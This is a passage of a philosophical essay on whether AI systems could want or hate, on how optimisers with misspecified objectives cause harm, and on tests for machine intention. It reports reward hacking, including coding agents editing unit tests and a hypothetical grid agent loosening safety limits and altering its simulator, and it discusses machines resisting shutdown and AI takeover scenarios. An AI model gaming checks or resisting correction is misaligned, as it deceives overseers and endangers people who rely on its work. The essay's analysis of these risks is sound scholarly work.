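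Keshet's case therefore depends on his other claims, that a model's states have no meaning for the model and that it never endorses an output as its own. He extends these claims to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several answers, because he thinks they select by likelihood or some score and not by recognising reasons. But his subject is moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent to make commitments and answer for them. Desire requires less, since a cat stalking a bird wants the bird even though it cannot answer for what it is doing.

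Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a different reason not to take a model's words at face value. When a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so the models' outputs have no literal meaning. If they are right, a model that produces the words "I want to win" has not said that it wants anything. But their argument starts from the claim that models lack the relevant attitudes, so it cannot also prove that claim. A machine might also have wants it never puts into words, as the cat does.

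Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, set aside the question of whether machines have minds and propose measuring their behaviour. Their "intentionality" is closer to acting with a purpose than to aboutness. Evaluators would give a system from 0 to 4 points each for purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being told to), temporal commitment (sticking to a plan over time) and coherence. The average determines a level, and higher levels call for closer human oversight. Level 3, for example, runs from 3.0 to just under 3.6. They estimate that a hypothetical AI system that drafts contracts and revises clauses on its own initiative would score about 3.0.

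They present the test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated. One weakness is that it uses a simple average. A system that scored 0 for coherence and 4 for each of the other four criteria would average 3.2 and reach level 3, even though its actions did not fit together as means to any end. The score also doesn't measure what a system is aiming at. A machine that drafts contracts and one trying to ruin someone could get the same marks, so a high score would be evidence of organised pursuit but not of hostility.

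### Inconsistent answers

Keshet observes that a language model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. Freire and colleagues report that the values models express can depend heavily on how a prompt is worded. Such inconsistency is evidence against models having stable desires, because a desire should explain what its owner does across many situations. A woman who wants her neighbour's business to fail wants it whether someone asks her by letter or by telephone. If a model favours one outcome when the question begins "Which is better" and the opposite outcome when it begins "Which would you prefer", it may have no single disposition that we could call a desire.

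Inconsistent answers don't settle whether a model has aims of its own, however. People also give different answers when a survey is worded differently. A model might take on a different character in each conversation and have desires that last only as long as the character does, which would be too short-lived for hatred. Or it might have a stable aim of pleasing its users, and contradict itself because it tells each of them what they want to hear.

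Consistency can be misleading too. If a system chooses at random between every pair of three options, its choices will form a consistent ranking three times out of four, because only two of the eight possible patterns are circular. With seven options there are 21 pairs, and random choices produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 tries. A test therefore needs many options before consistency means much. It also needs to vary their order and descriptions, because a system that always picked whatever came first in the alphabet would rank the options consistently without having any interest in them.

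Better evidence would come from how a system behaves when the outcome is hard to achieve. Researchers could block its usual route and see whether it finds another, or make it give up something else to achieve the outcome and see whether it does. They could interrupt it and see whether it returns to the task. They could also remove any instruction to pursue the outcome, since an AI agent that sells relentlessly because its user told it to may have no interest in selling. The orderly choices that Brown and Young found in their maze agents are a modest start toward such evidence.

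Evidence from inside the system would be stronger still. List says that a state is the difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without that state, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. Researchers who found what looked like a representation of a goal could test both conditions by removing it to see whether the system stopped pursuing the goal, then restoring it in new situations to see whether the pursuit resumed. Experimenters did something similar for a belief-like state when they altered a network's representation of an Othello board. A comparable result for a goal, across many situations, would make it hard to maintain that the desire existed only in the observer's interpretation.

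### From wanting to hating

A machine could pass all these tests and still not hate anyone. A chess engine that really wanted to win wouldn't need to have any opinion of its opponent, and most of what people want has nothing to do with harming anyone.

Altehenger and colleagues imagine a machine that comes much closer to being hostile or hateful: a combat drone whose only intrinsic desire in combat is to kill people. It wants harm for its own sake and would go on killing even if this did nothing to help its side win. Yet nothing in their description implies that it regards anyone as bad. It may want deaths the way a stamp collector wants stamps, without ill will toward anyone.

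The drone can want people dead without having a negative view of them. It ranks outcomes, with deaths at the top, whereas a hater has a view of what the hated person is like. That view makes a hater sorry to hear of the person's success. The drone wouldn't care whether anyone was admired or disgraced, unless it made them easier to kill.

To make the drone capable of hatred, its engineers would have to give it a lasting representation of some person or group as bad, and connect this to its desires so that it wanted them dead because it considered them bad. Having desires doesn't make this addition likely. The cat, for example, wants the bird and will kill it if it can, but doesn't think the bird is bad.

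## How an optimiser with the wrong objective does harm

Most worries about powerful AI concern a machine that, unlike the combat drone, doesn't aim to kill people. One example is the machine that converts the earth into paperclip factories. Its objective is misspecified, meaning that the objective leaves out or misstates something the designers care about. The designers wanted paperclips and also wanted to go on living, but they put only the paperclips into the objective.

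Several critics accept that an optimiser with the wrong objective could cause a catastrophe without hating anyone, but reject the claim that such a catastrophe is likely. People often confuse these two claims.

### "The AI does not hate you"

The best-known statement of the first claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* dated 31 August 2006, he wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," and added that it can use your atoms for something else. The wording became "neither hates you, nor loves you" when the chapter was published in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), but people still quote the draft.

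In the chapter, the sentence describes an AI that thinks far faster than people do and has molecular nanotechnology, which would let it build things molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky supposes that this AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. This would kill everyone unless the AI took account of the effect on living things. The sentence therefore doesn't apply to a machine that can't get at anyone's atoms.

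Yudkowsky also argues against the habit of imagining non-human minds in human terms. Early in the draft, he describes old science fiction magazines whose covers showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. In an experiment he cites, participants heard stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered the whole earth, and they still pictured it in human terms. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) likewise regard the idea of robots rebelling because they resent their low status as science fiction. They think it more plausible that AIs will have other uses for scarce resources that people need to survive.

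In his chapter, Yudkowsky warns against inferring what an AI would want to do from what it could do. By that standard, an argument that an AI would use our atoms must show that it has a reason to as well as the ability. The full argument has four premises.

1. A highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including one that gives people no weight.
2. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better with more resources and less interference.
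3. People live on resources that the machine could use, and they might interfere with it.
4. If the machine's goal doesn't concern people, it has no reason to spare them when killing them would help.

It follows that a sufficiently powerful machine with such a goal would have a reason to kill people and no reason not to. The argument does not assume that the machine hates anyone. Whether the machine would intend the deaths and whether its lack of concern would itself be a moral fault are separate questions.

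### Whether intelligence brings better goals

The first premise is the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. A machine could use this skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

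A machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity might destroy it even while understanding that this is wrong. Hume's followers argue that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom agrees that this view would support his thesis but doesn't want to depend on it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a stronger desire might override them, or the machine might be superb at planning without ever acquiring them.

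Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit to show that someone can be intelligent without having good sense. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, and he may be right, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. A philosopher who insists that a fully rational being must care about others can therefore accept Bostrom's thesis, though she would have to add that a machine could be extremely dangerous without being fully rational.

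The thesis is convincing as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't cover which goals machines are likely to have. Bostrom also thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with human-like values. This is less certain now than in 2012, because developers train language models on human writing and don't write a goal into them directly.

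### Different goals, similar means

The second premise is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Some things are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It will calculate more if nobody switches it off, so preventing a shutdown would serve its goal. Preventing anyone from changing the goal would serve it too, because a machine whose goal had become counting sand would stop calculating digits. Better technology would speed up its work, and more matter and energy would let it build more computers.

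The machine would pursue these things only as means to its objective. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return, which most people do to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill in tax forms, and he thinks it is misleading to talk about an AI's "drives" as if it felt urges.

Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could lead a machine to acquire resources without limit. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and count them, but there would still be a tiny chance that it had miscounted, so it could keep building equipment to check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would continue as long as its objective didn't penalise checking and no other action served that objective better.

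The same reasoning makes good behaviour hard to interpret. The pi machine has a reason to cooperate with people while they are useful to it. Bostrom points out that it would stop cooperating at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity. This would look like betrayal, but the machine's attitude to people would not have changed.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis. An agent may not gain from acquiring resources if it lacks the technology to use them efficiently, or if rivals have already taken what is available. Not every agent benefits from becoming more intelligent, either. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

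A more basic difficulty is that "a wide range of final goals" may not include the goals that machines will actually have. There are endless possible goals, and nobody has a neutral way of counting them. A machine might have the goal of finishing a translation by noon using only one dictionary, and no goals for anything later. Extra resources, such as a second planet, would do little to help it. The machine with the 32 paperclips keeps checking only because its goal is to make the probability of success as high as possible. It would stop if its goal required only a 99 per cent probability.

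The kind of objective also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score the agent's actions directly, for example by how closely they match what a person would do. An objective that scores outcomes rewards any strategy that works, including strategies nobody has thought of. An agent that only imitates people has much less room to find such a strategy. The second premise is therefore most plausible for machines that pursue large, open-ended outcomes with no stopping point.

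### Why it might not leave people alone

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a completely indifferent machine that wanted resources wouldn't need to choose between mining asteroids and using the earth. It could do both, provided it got more energy out of the earth than it spent getting it. It could also kill everyone without touching them, because the earth would freeze if the machine surrounded the sun with equipment to collect its light.

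Soares's second reason is that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the machine to get rid of people than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. In this case the machine would be acting against people as such, much as Hobbes's landowner attacks neighbours who might attack him, but it still wouldn't need to think badly of them.

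One reader of a 2016 blog post about Yudkowsky's argument quoted the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mainly in one another. He points out that people are much cleverer than ants but exterminate only the few that get into their houses. Another reader answered that ants do useful ecological work. Builders also routinely destroy ants' nests without thinking about the ants, so the comparison is less reassuring than it seems. The harm a machine did in this way would depend on how much of the world it used to pursue its objective.

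Soares also argues that people keep cows because they can't yet turn the same ingredients into something more useful. When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell dramatically, and those that remain survive largely because some people like them. An indifferent machine wouldn't like people in this way, so they would be safe only as long as they were useful or too hard to remove.

### An objective that leaves something out

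*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical account of how an incomplete objective does damage. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them.

- The person is better off whenever one attribute increases and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited, and having more of any attribute uses up more of them.
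- Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- The robot's score rises with every attribute in its objective and doesn't depend on the others at all.
- The objective never changes, and the robot goes on improving its score as far as possible.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's objective will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in its objective, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

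This isn't always bad for the person, who might not mind losing the missing attribute if she gained enough of the others. The second theorem gives the condition under which she is bound to lose. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If so, and if the missing attributes can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push her welfare below any given level, whatever method it uses to improve its score.

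A small example shows how this works. Suppose there are 10 units of some resource to divide between a good m, which the designers measure, and a good h, which they don't. The true value of a division is

ln m + ln h

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The best division is an even one. With 5 units each, the true value is 1.61 + 1.61, or about 3.22. But the designers score the machine only on ln m.

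| m | h | Score (ln m) | True value (ln m + ln h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

If the machine starts with 1 unit of m, its early work raises both its score and the true value, so the designers have good reason to be pleased. After the halfway point, the score continues to rise while the true value falls. The worst step in the table is the last, from 9 units to 9.99, which raises the score by only 0.10 but reduces the true value by 4.50. If the machine could reduce h to 0.0001, the true value would be about −6.91, and it would keep falling without limit as h approached zero.

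The machine doesn't dislike h, because its objective contains no term for h. Unlike a machine with a spiteful preference, it would never give up any m just to destroy h. But when taking from h is the way to get more m, both machines would take as much as they could, and the people who needed h would be no better off with the indifferent machine.

The loss depends on two assumptions. The first is that people need some of both goods. If the true value were m + h, every division of the 10 units would be worth 10, and the machine could use all 10 units for m without doing any harm. The second is that the two goods compete for the same resource. If the machine could increase m without using anything that h required, its objective would give it no reason to change h.

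Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a website that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that none of the amounts can be negative, and that revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, the total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four amounts are 5. But the system will go on to raise revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and reduce diversity and well-being to zero. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

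The paper also discusses two remedies. The first is to have the robot keep everything outside its objective exactly as it was. Any improvement in a suitably chosen score is then a real improvement, but this is hard to arrange because the designers would need to protect things they hadn't thought of. The second is for people to keep revising the objective. This fails in the worst case, because a sufficiently wasteful robot could do great damage before the first revision, and the safest course would be to switch it off immediately. But if the robot wastes nothing, and people reward it for whatever they currently care about most, small changes will leave them better off. The designers in the example could start by rewarding m, then add h to the score when m reached 5.

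### Why competence is the danger, and why malice would be worse

Marklund and colleagues compare robots with different objectives. One takes random actions, so it falls over and lies on the floor, useless but harmless. Another is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary objective unrelated to what its designers want. It is likely to rearrange the world beyond recognition, which would be a catastrophe. On this account, the danger comes from the robot's skill at pursuing its objective, since a clumsy robot with the same objective would do little damage.

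They also consider an agent that maximises the exact opposite of what its designers want, and say that it would typically do much worse than one with an arbitrary objective. This agent is the closest of the three to a hater, although it needn't regard anyone as bad. Even if indifference is enough for catastrophe, hatred could still make a difference, because a machine that wanted people to suffer would have a reason to keep them alive, while an indifferent one might kill everyone and stop there.

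Their main theorem concerns how much the designers would have to tell a machine to make it safe. It gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about their preferences that the objective must contain:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the average probability that a capable agent could bring about whichever outcome is easiest to attain. D is larger when pursuing an arbitrary objective gives a worse result compared with the level the designers consider safe. Dividing by p accounts for the designers' need to identify many safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be unattainable.

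Suppose the safe level is 0.5, an arbitrary objective would yield about 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4, so the objective must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues get much larger figures because they suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that designers might need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

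The theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences aren't like that, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues accept this limitation and prove a second version in which similar outcomes form groups of equal value, and they argue that the required information could still be enormous. But the second version assumes that nothing learned about one group applies to another, so it doesn't show how much a machine could work out from a few clear examples.

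They also prove that an objective containing very little information can be useful if its designers limit how hard the machine pursues it. In the example with m and h, this would mean stopping the machine near the even split. Developers already do something like this when they stop training early or penalise a language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

### Trained systems that exploit their objectives

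Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want. Marklund and colleagues cite 2026 research on coding agents that changed unit tests to improve their results on benchmarks. A unit test is a short program that checks whether software works. Someone who wants working software may reward an agent for every test it passes, but an agent that can edit the tests can pass them all without fixing the software. The number of tests passed is like m in the example, and working software is like h. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, also regularly cheated on coding tasks.

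These cases support the first step of the argument by showing that trained systems do find ways to satisfy a measure without doing what the measure was for. We can explain this without supposing that a coding agent has anything against the programmer. But the harm is usually small. Marklund and colleagues describe most examples in the earlier literature as benign and say that designers can typically fix a particular flaw once they find it.

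They imagine a more serious case in which a power company rewards a superintelligent coding agent for reducing the number of outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts parts of itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the new settings pass. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The agent has done much the same as the one that edited its unit tests, but here people depend on the grid that the tests were meant to protect.

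Recommendation systems may already have done harm on a large scale. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that rewarding clicks and other measures of engagement has contributed to misinformation, addiction and polarisation online. It is hard to tell how much of this the objective caused, since people also seek out such material themselves. Still, the designers' choice of what to measure is a better explanation than a desire in the software to make its users miserable.

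### An AI that cares a little

The fourth premise requires the machine to be completely indifferent to people. A machine that cared about them even slightly might spare them if it lost little enough by doing so. In a reply to Soares, a commenter named Paul estimates that a powerful AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the earth habitable might delay its plans by about a month. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is roughly $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on strangers, endangered animals and gods they doubt exist.

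If Paul is right about how few resources an AI would need to keep people alive, a machine's attitude to people matters more than Yudkowsky's sentence suggests. Even a very small preference for people's survival or for their deaths would outweigh the value of their atoms. Paul includes an AI that doesn't much like humans among the ways things could go badly. He thinks people are more likely to die because rival AIs are fighting each other, or because a fairly weak AI uses threats or killing to take control. He thinks an AI takeover would be reasonably likely to cause billions of deaths, but puts the chance nearer to 50 per cent than to 99.

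Soares accepts that his argument doesn't by itself show that people will probably die. He meant only to explain what a wholly indifferent AI would do, and says that showing AIs won't care about people takes a further argument. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he thinks such an AI might replace people with improved copies, which he wouldn't count as survival.

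Yudkowsky and Soares develop this answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a preference for preserving something is rarely an agent's only preference. People who want to protect nature might still remove the parasites that cause animals agony if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit people to fit its other preferences. Or it might care about "people getting what they want" but count every animal as a person, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals on earth. They offer these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions.

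This is a good reply to someone who assumes that a little concern would be enough for a good future, but a weaker one to someone who only hopes to survive. Some of their examples leave people alive, though confined, manipulated or badly governed, and they don't show that the fatal kinds of concern are more common than the others. They mostly expect that AIs won't pick up such preferences from human writing, because they regard caring about all sorts of things as a human peculiarity. If they are wrong, the machine would no longer be indifferent, and its behaviour would depend on exactly what it cared about.

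### Whether catastrophe is likely

In 2016, Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the argument he rejected. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and that an AI doesn't need to hate people to hurt them. But he didn't believe that AIs would become vastly more capable in a short time, and he thought their not being automatically nice was a flimsy reason to worry, since no species is, including ours. He said Yudkowsky's conclusion required showing that AIs have a significant chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found this plausible only because governments might build such AIs on purpose, and he feared those AIs no more than he feared the governments.

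Caplan is right that "not automatically nice" is a much weaker claim than "probably dangerous". But his answers don't fit together well. One of his readers noticed that if an AI with an ordinary goal can hurt people without hating them, someone could build a dangerous one by accident, without a malevolent government. Caplan can avoid this conclusion only by relying on his doubt that AIs will become powerful enough quickly enough. He wrote that he would be grateful to see self-driving cars within ten years, and driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers well before the ten years were up. This suggests that he underestimated the pace of progress, but it doesn't show that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful before anyone could respond.

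*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have almost no evidence that AIs trained by current methods will develop alien goals. Millions of people use these systems every day in situations that training never covered, and they rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. When the systems misbehave, they do so in recognisably human ways, such as cheating or flattering people. The paper also says that the theory explains events only after they have happened. That isn't quite fair to Yudkowsky, who told Caplan he would be "pretty shocked" if life continued as normal two years after an AI passed a very demanding hour-long test of all the human abilities that conversation can reveal.

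The point about human-like behaviour is a good objection to the idea that AIs must have strange goals, but the omitted-attribute result doesn't depend on those goals being strange. A student who cheats in an exam and a manager who cuts maintenance to meet a target are both acting in very human ways, and both can do damage by pursuing a score that leaves something out. Barnett and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a real risk for future systems but deny that it is a good reason to expect extinction.

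Barnett and colleagues' strongest argument is that developers will be able to correct mistakes along the way. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer by building them, watching them fail and improving them, and language models have become easier to control in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this will stop working once an AI is powerful enough to resist correction, because nobody would be left to learn from a fatal mistake. Barnett and colleagues reply that there will be a long intermediate period in which AIs can resist some attempts at control but not others, and that developers can use this period to find and fix problems.

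How much this period would help depends partly on what developers measure. In the example with m and h, they could easily correct the objective at the halfway point if they tracked h. If they looked only at the machine's score, they would see it rise at every step.

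## Harm as side effect, means or end

A machine with a misspecified objective can kill people without hating them, but it may still intend to kill them. The deaths might be a side effect of its plan, a means to its goal, or the goal itself. One condition of hatred is that the agent wants the harm as an end. To tell which of the three cases applies, we need a definition of intention that covers machines.

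### A test for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for intention. An agent intended an outcome if some other available action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow without watering, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow.

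In another example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The insurance money is worth 20 to him and an undamaged garage is worth 5, so he prefers to burn it. If leaving the garage alone also brought him the money, that would be worth 25 and he would not start the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If leaving it alone also destroyed Alice's car, that would still be worth only 5 and he would still start the fire. The loss of the car is therefore a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

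Under this test, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that has to get beans, operate an espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has fetched the coffee. If any of these steps were guaranteed to happen anyway, the robot could leave that step out of its plan, so it intends all of them, including resisting being switched off, which it does only for the sake of the coffee.

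This simple test fails when an agent has several reasons. Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough by itself. Suppose each is worth 4 to her and the gift costs her 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If keeping the money also helped people, keeping it would be worth 4, which is less than 7, so she would still give. The test therefore implies that she doesn't intend to help anyone.

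Ward and colleagues solve this by looking for a set of outcomes that would together make the alternative just as good. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to such a set and no smaller part of the set would be enough. Any two of Alice's reasons are worth 8, which is more than 7, so each reason belongs to such a set and she intends all three outcomes. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but she doesn't intend this, because any set that includes the newsletter would do just as well without it.

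A program can benefit from a lucky outcome without intending it. For example, a program that recommends videos to maximise viewing time might benefit when a user falls asleep with the app running. It doesn't intend this, because the user would have fallen asleep whatever it recommended.

### What the test assumes

On this definition, intention depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss a familiar philosophical case in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

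It is hard to discover what an AI system believes, so Ward and colleagues also define a behavioural version of the test. Experimenters bring about an outcome themselves and see whether the system changes what it does. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the player has to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level as before, so it did not intend to get the coin, or at least getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

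Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it began dropping hints about yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana straight away, but kept hinting about bananas when the user mentioned an apple instead.

The two versions of the test are equivalent only under strong assumptions: the system must do whatever best serves its goals under every change the experimenters might make, and must change its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues accept that it is unclear how far language models meet this standard. In one of their trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. It is at least as likely that GPT-4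 hadn't recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

A more basic objection to behavioural definitions is that they attribute intentions to simple devices. A thermostat won't turn on the heating if sunshine has already warmed the room, so by the behavioural test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition could cover a very broad range of systems, but say it is more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. Searle would answer that adjusting to circumstances never shows that a machine has purposes of its own. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Ward and colleagues cite, warns against using words like "believes" and "intends" for AI systems at all.

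The critics are right that passing the test doesn't prove that a system has intentions. But if we have other reasons to think that it has goals and makes plans, the test is a good way to separate what it is trying to bring about from the side effects. We have such a reason in the case of the paperclip maximiser, because the story gives it a goal.

### Three ways to kill people for paperclips

Three versions of the paperclip maximiser harm people in different ways. In the first, fumes from its factories kill people, and a cleaner process would make fewer paperclips. In the second, it takes people apart to use the material in their bodies. In the third, it disables people because they might switch it off. The table gives invented scores, in billions of paperclips, for the machine's plan and for an alternative that spares people. The fourth column gives the alternative's score if it were also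 guaranteed to cause the outcome.

| Outcome | Machine's plan | Alternative | Alternative with the outcome guaranteed | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fumes: people die | 100 | 90 | 90 | No |
| Bodies: machine gets the material | 100 | 99 | 100 | Yes |
| Bodies: people die | 100 | 99 | 99 | No |
| Off switch: people can't use it | 98 | 90 | 100 | Yes |

The deaths from the fumes are like the loss of Alice's car. They don't help the machine make paperclips, and the cleaner process would be worse for that purpose even if it killed people too. But the machine may still kill people intentionally in some sense. By the standard that Setiya applies to the man pumping poisoned water, it does if it knows what the fumes will do. Lawyers likewise recognise "indirect intent", which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Ward and colleagues give the example of someone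 who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it.

In the third version, the machine intends to disable people in the same way that the coffee robot intends to resist shutdown. It makes 2 billion fewer paperclips if it disables them, but it would make 10 billion fewer on average if it ignored them, because they might switch it off. If it disables people by killing them, it also intends their deaths, because their deaths are its means of keeping them from using the switch.

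The second version is the strangest. The machine intends to get the material and to take people apart, but according to the test it doesn't intend them to die, because their deaths alone would give it no more material. If it had to kill them first to keep them still, the test would count their deaths as intended. Philosophers have been arguing about cases like this for decades.

### Double effect and the problem of closeness

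Philosophers trace the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the general idea is that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The standard illustration compares two pilots. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Many people think only the tactical bomber could be justified.

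The doctrine of double effect wouldn't excuse the paperclip machine whose fumes kill people. It requires the good effect to be important enough to make up for the harm, and a few more paperclips don't make up for anybody's death. On plausible versions of the doctrine, the agent must also try to minimize the harm.

The lack of any excuse for a harm can easily influence our judgement of what the machine intended. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one workman. If this saves five other workmen, people tend to call the death a side effect. If it only saves a rare wildflower, they are more inclined to say that the person intended the workman to die. Killing people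 for paperclips is much like killing a man for a wildflower, so many people will probably feel that the machine must have intended the deaths. That feeling is weak evidence of intention, because it may come from how bad the deaths are.

The machine that takes people apart raises a difficulty known as the problem of closeness. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's example of it. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him while flood water rises. They have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". But it is hard to explain why this would be ridiculous, since his death does nothing to help them.

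*Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) reports that Jonathan Bennett made the same point about the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead until the government surrenders. The bomber's plan would still have worked if they turned out to have been safe in deep shelters. McMahan points out that agents who intend only what they strictly need would hardly ever intend a death, so the doctrine would forbid almost nothing.

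Ward and colleagues' test gives different results in these two cases. If the civilians were going to die even without a raid, and the sight of the dead made the government surrender, the bomber wouldn't need to carry out the raid. The test therefore implies that he intends their deaths, because their deaths make them look dead. But if the man were going to die even without the dynamite, his body would still block the exit, so the explorers would still need to use the dynamite. The test therefore implies that they don't intend his death, a conclusion Foot found ridiculous.

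One solution is to say that a harm is too close to count as a side effect if the intended outcome constitutes it rather than merely causing it, as FitzPatrick (2006) argues in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*. This works well for the paperclip maximiser. Fumes cause a death by damaging someone's lungs, whereas taking a person apart for raw material is itself the destruction of that person. Without a supplement of this kind to the test, a machine could avoid intending almost any harm as long as its plan described people only as sources of material.

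### Using people and removing them

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to avoid the problem of closeness. He calls it direct agency when an agent harms victims by deliberately involving them in something to further its purpose, whether or not it intends the harm itself. He thinks direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. Unlike the machine with the fumes, the machine that takes people apart clearly involves them in its plan, so there is no need to decide whether it intends their deaths.

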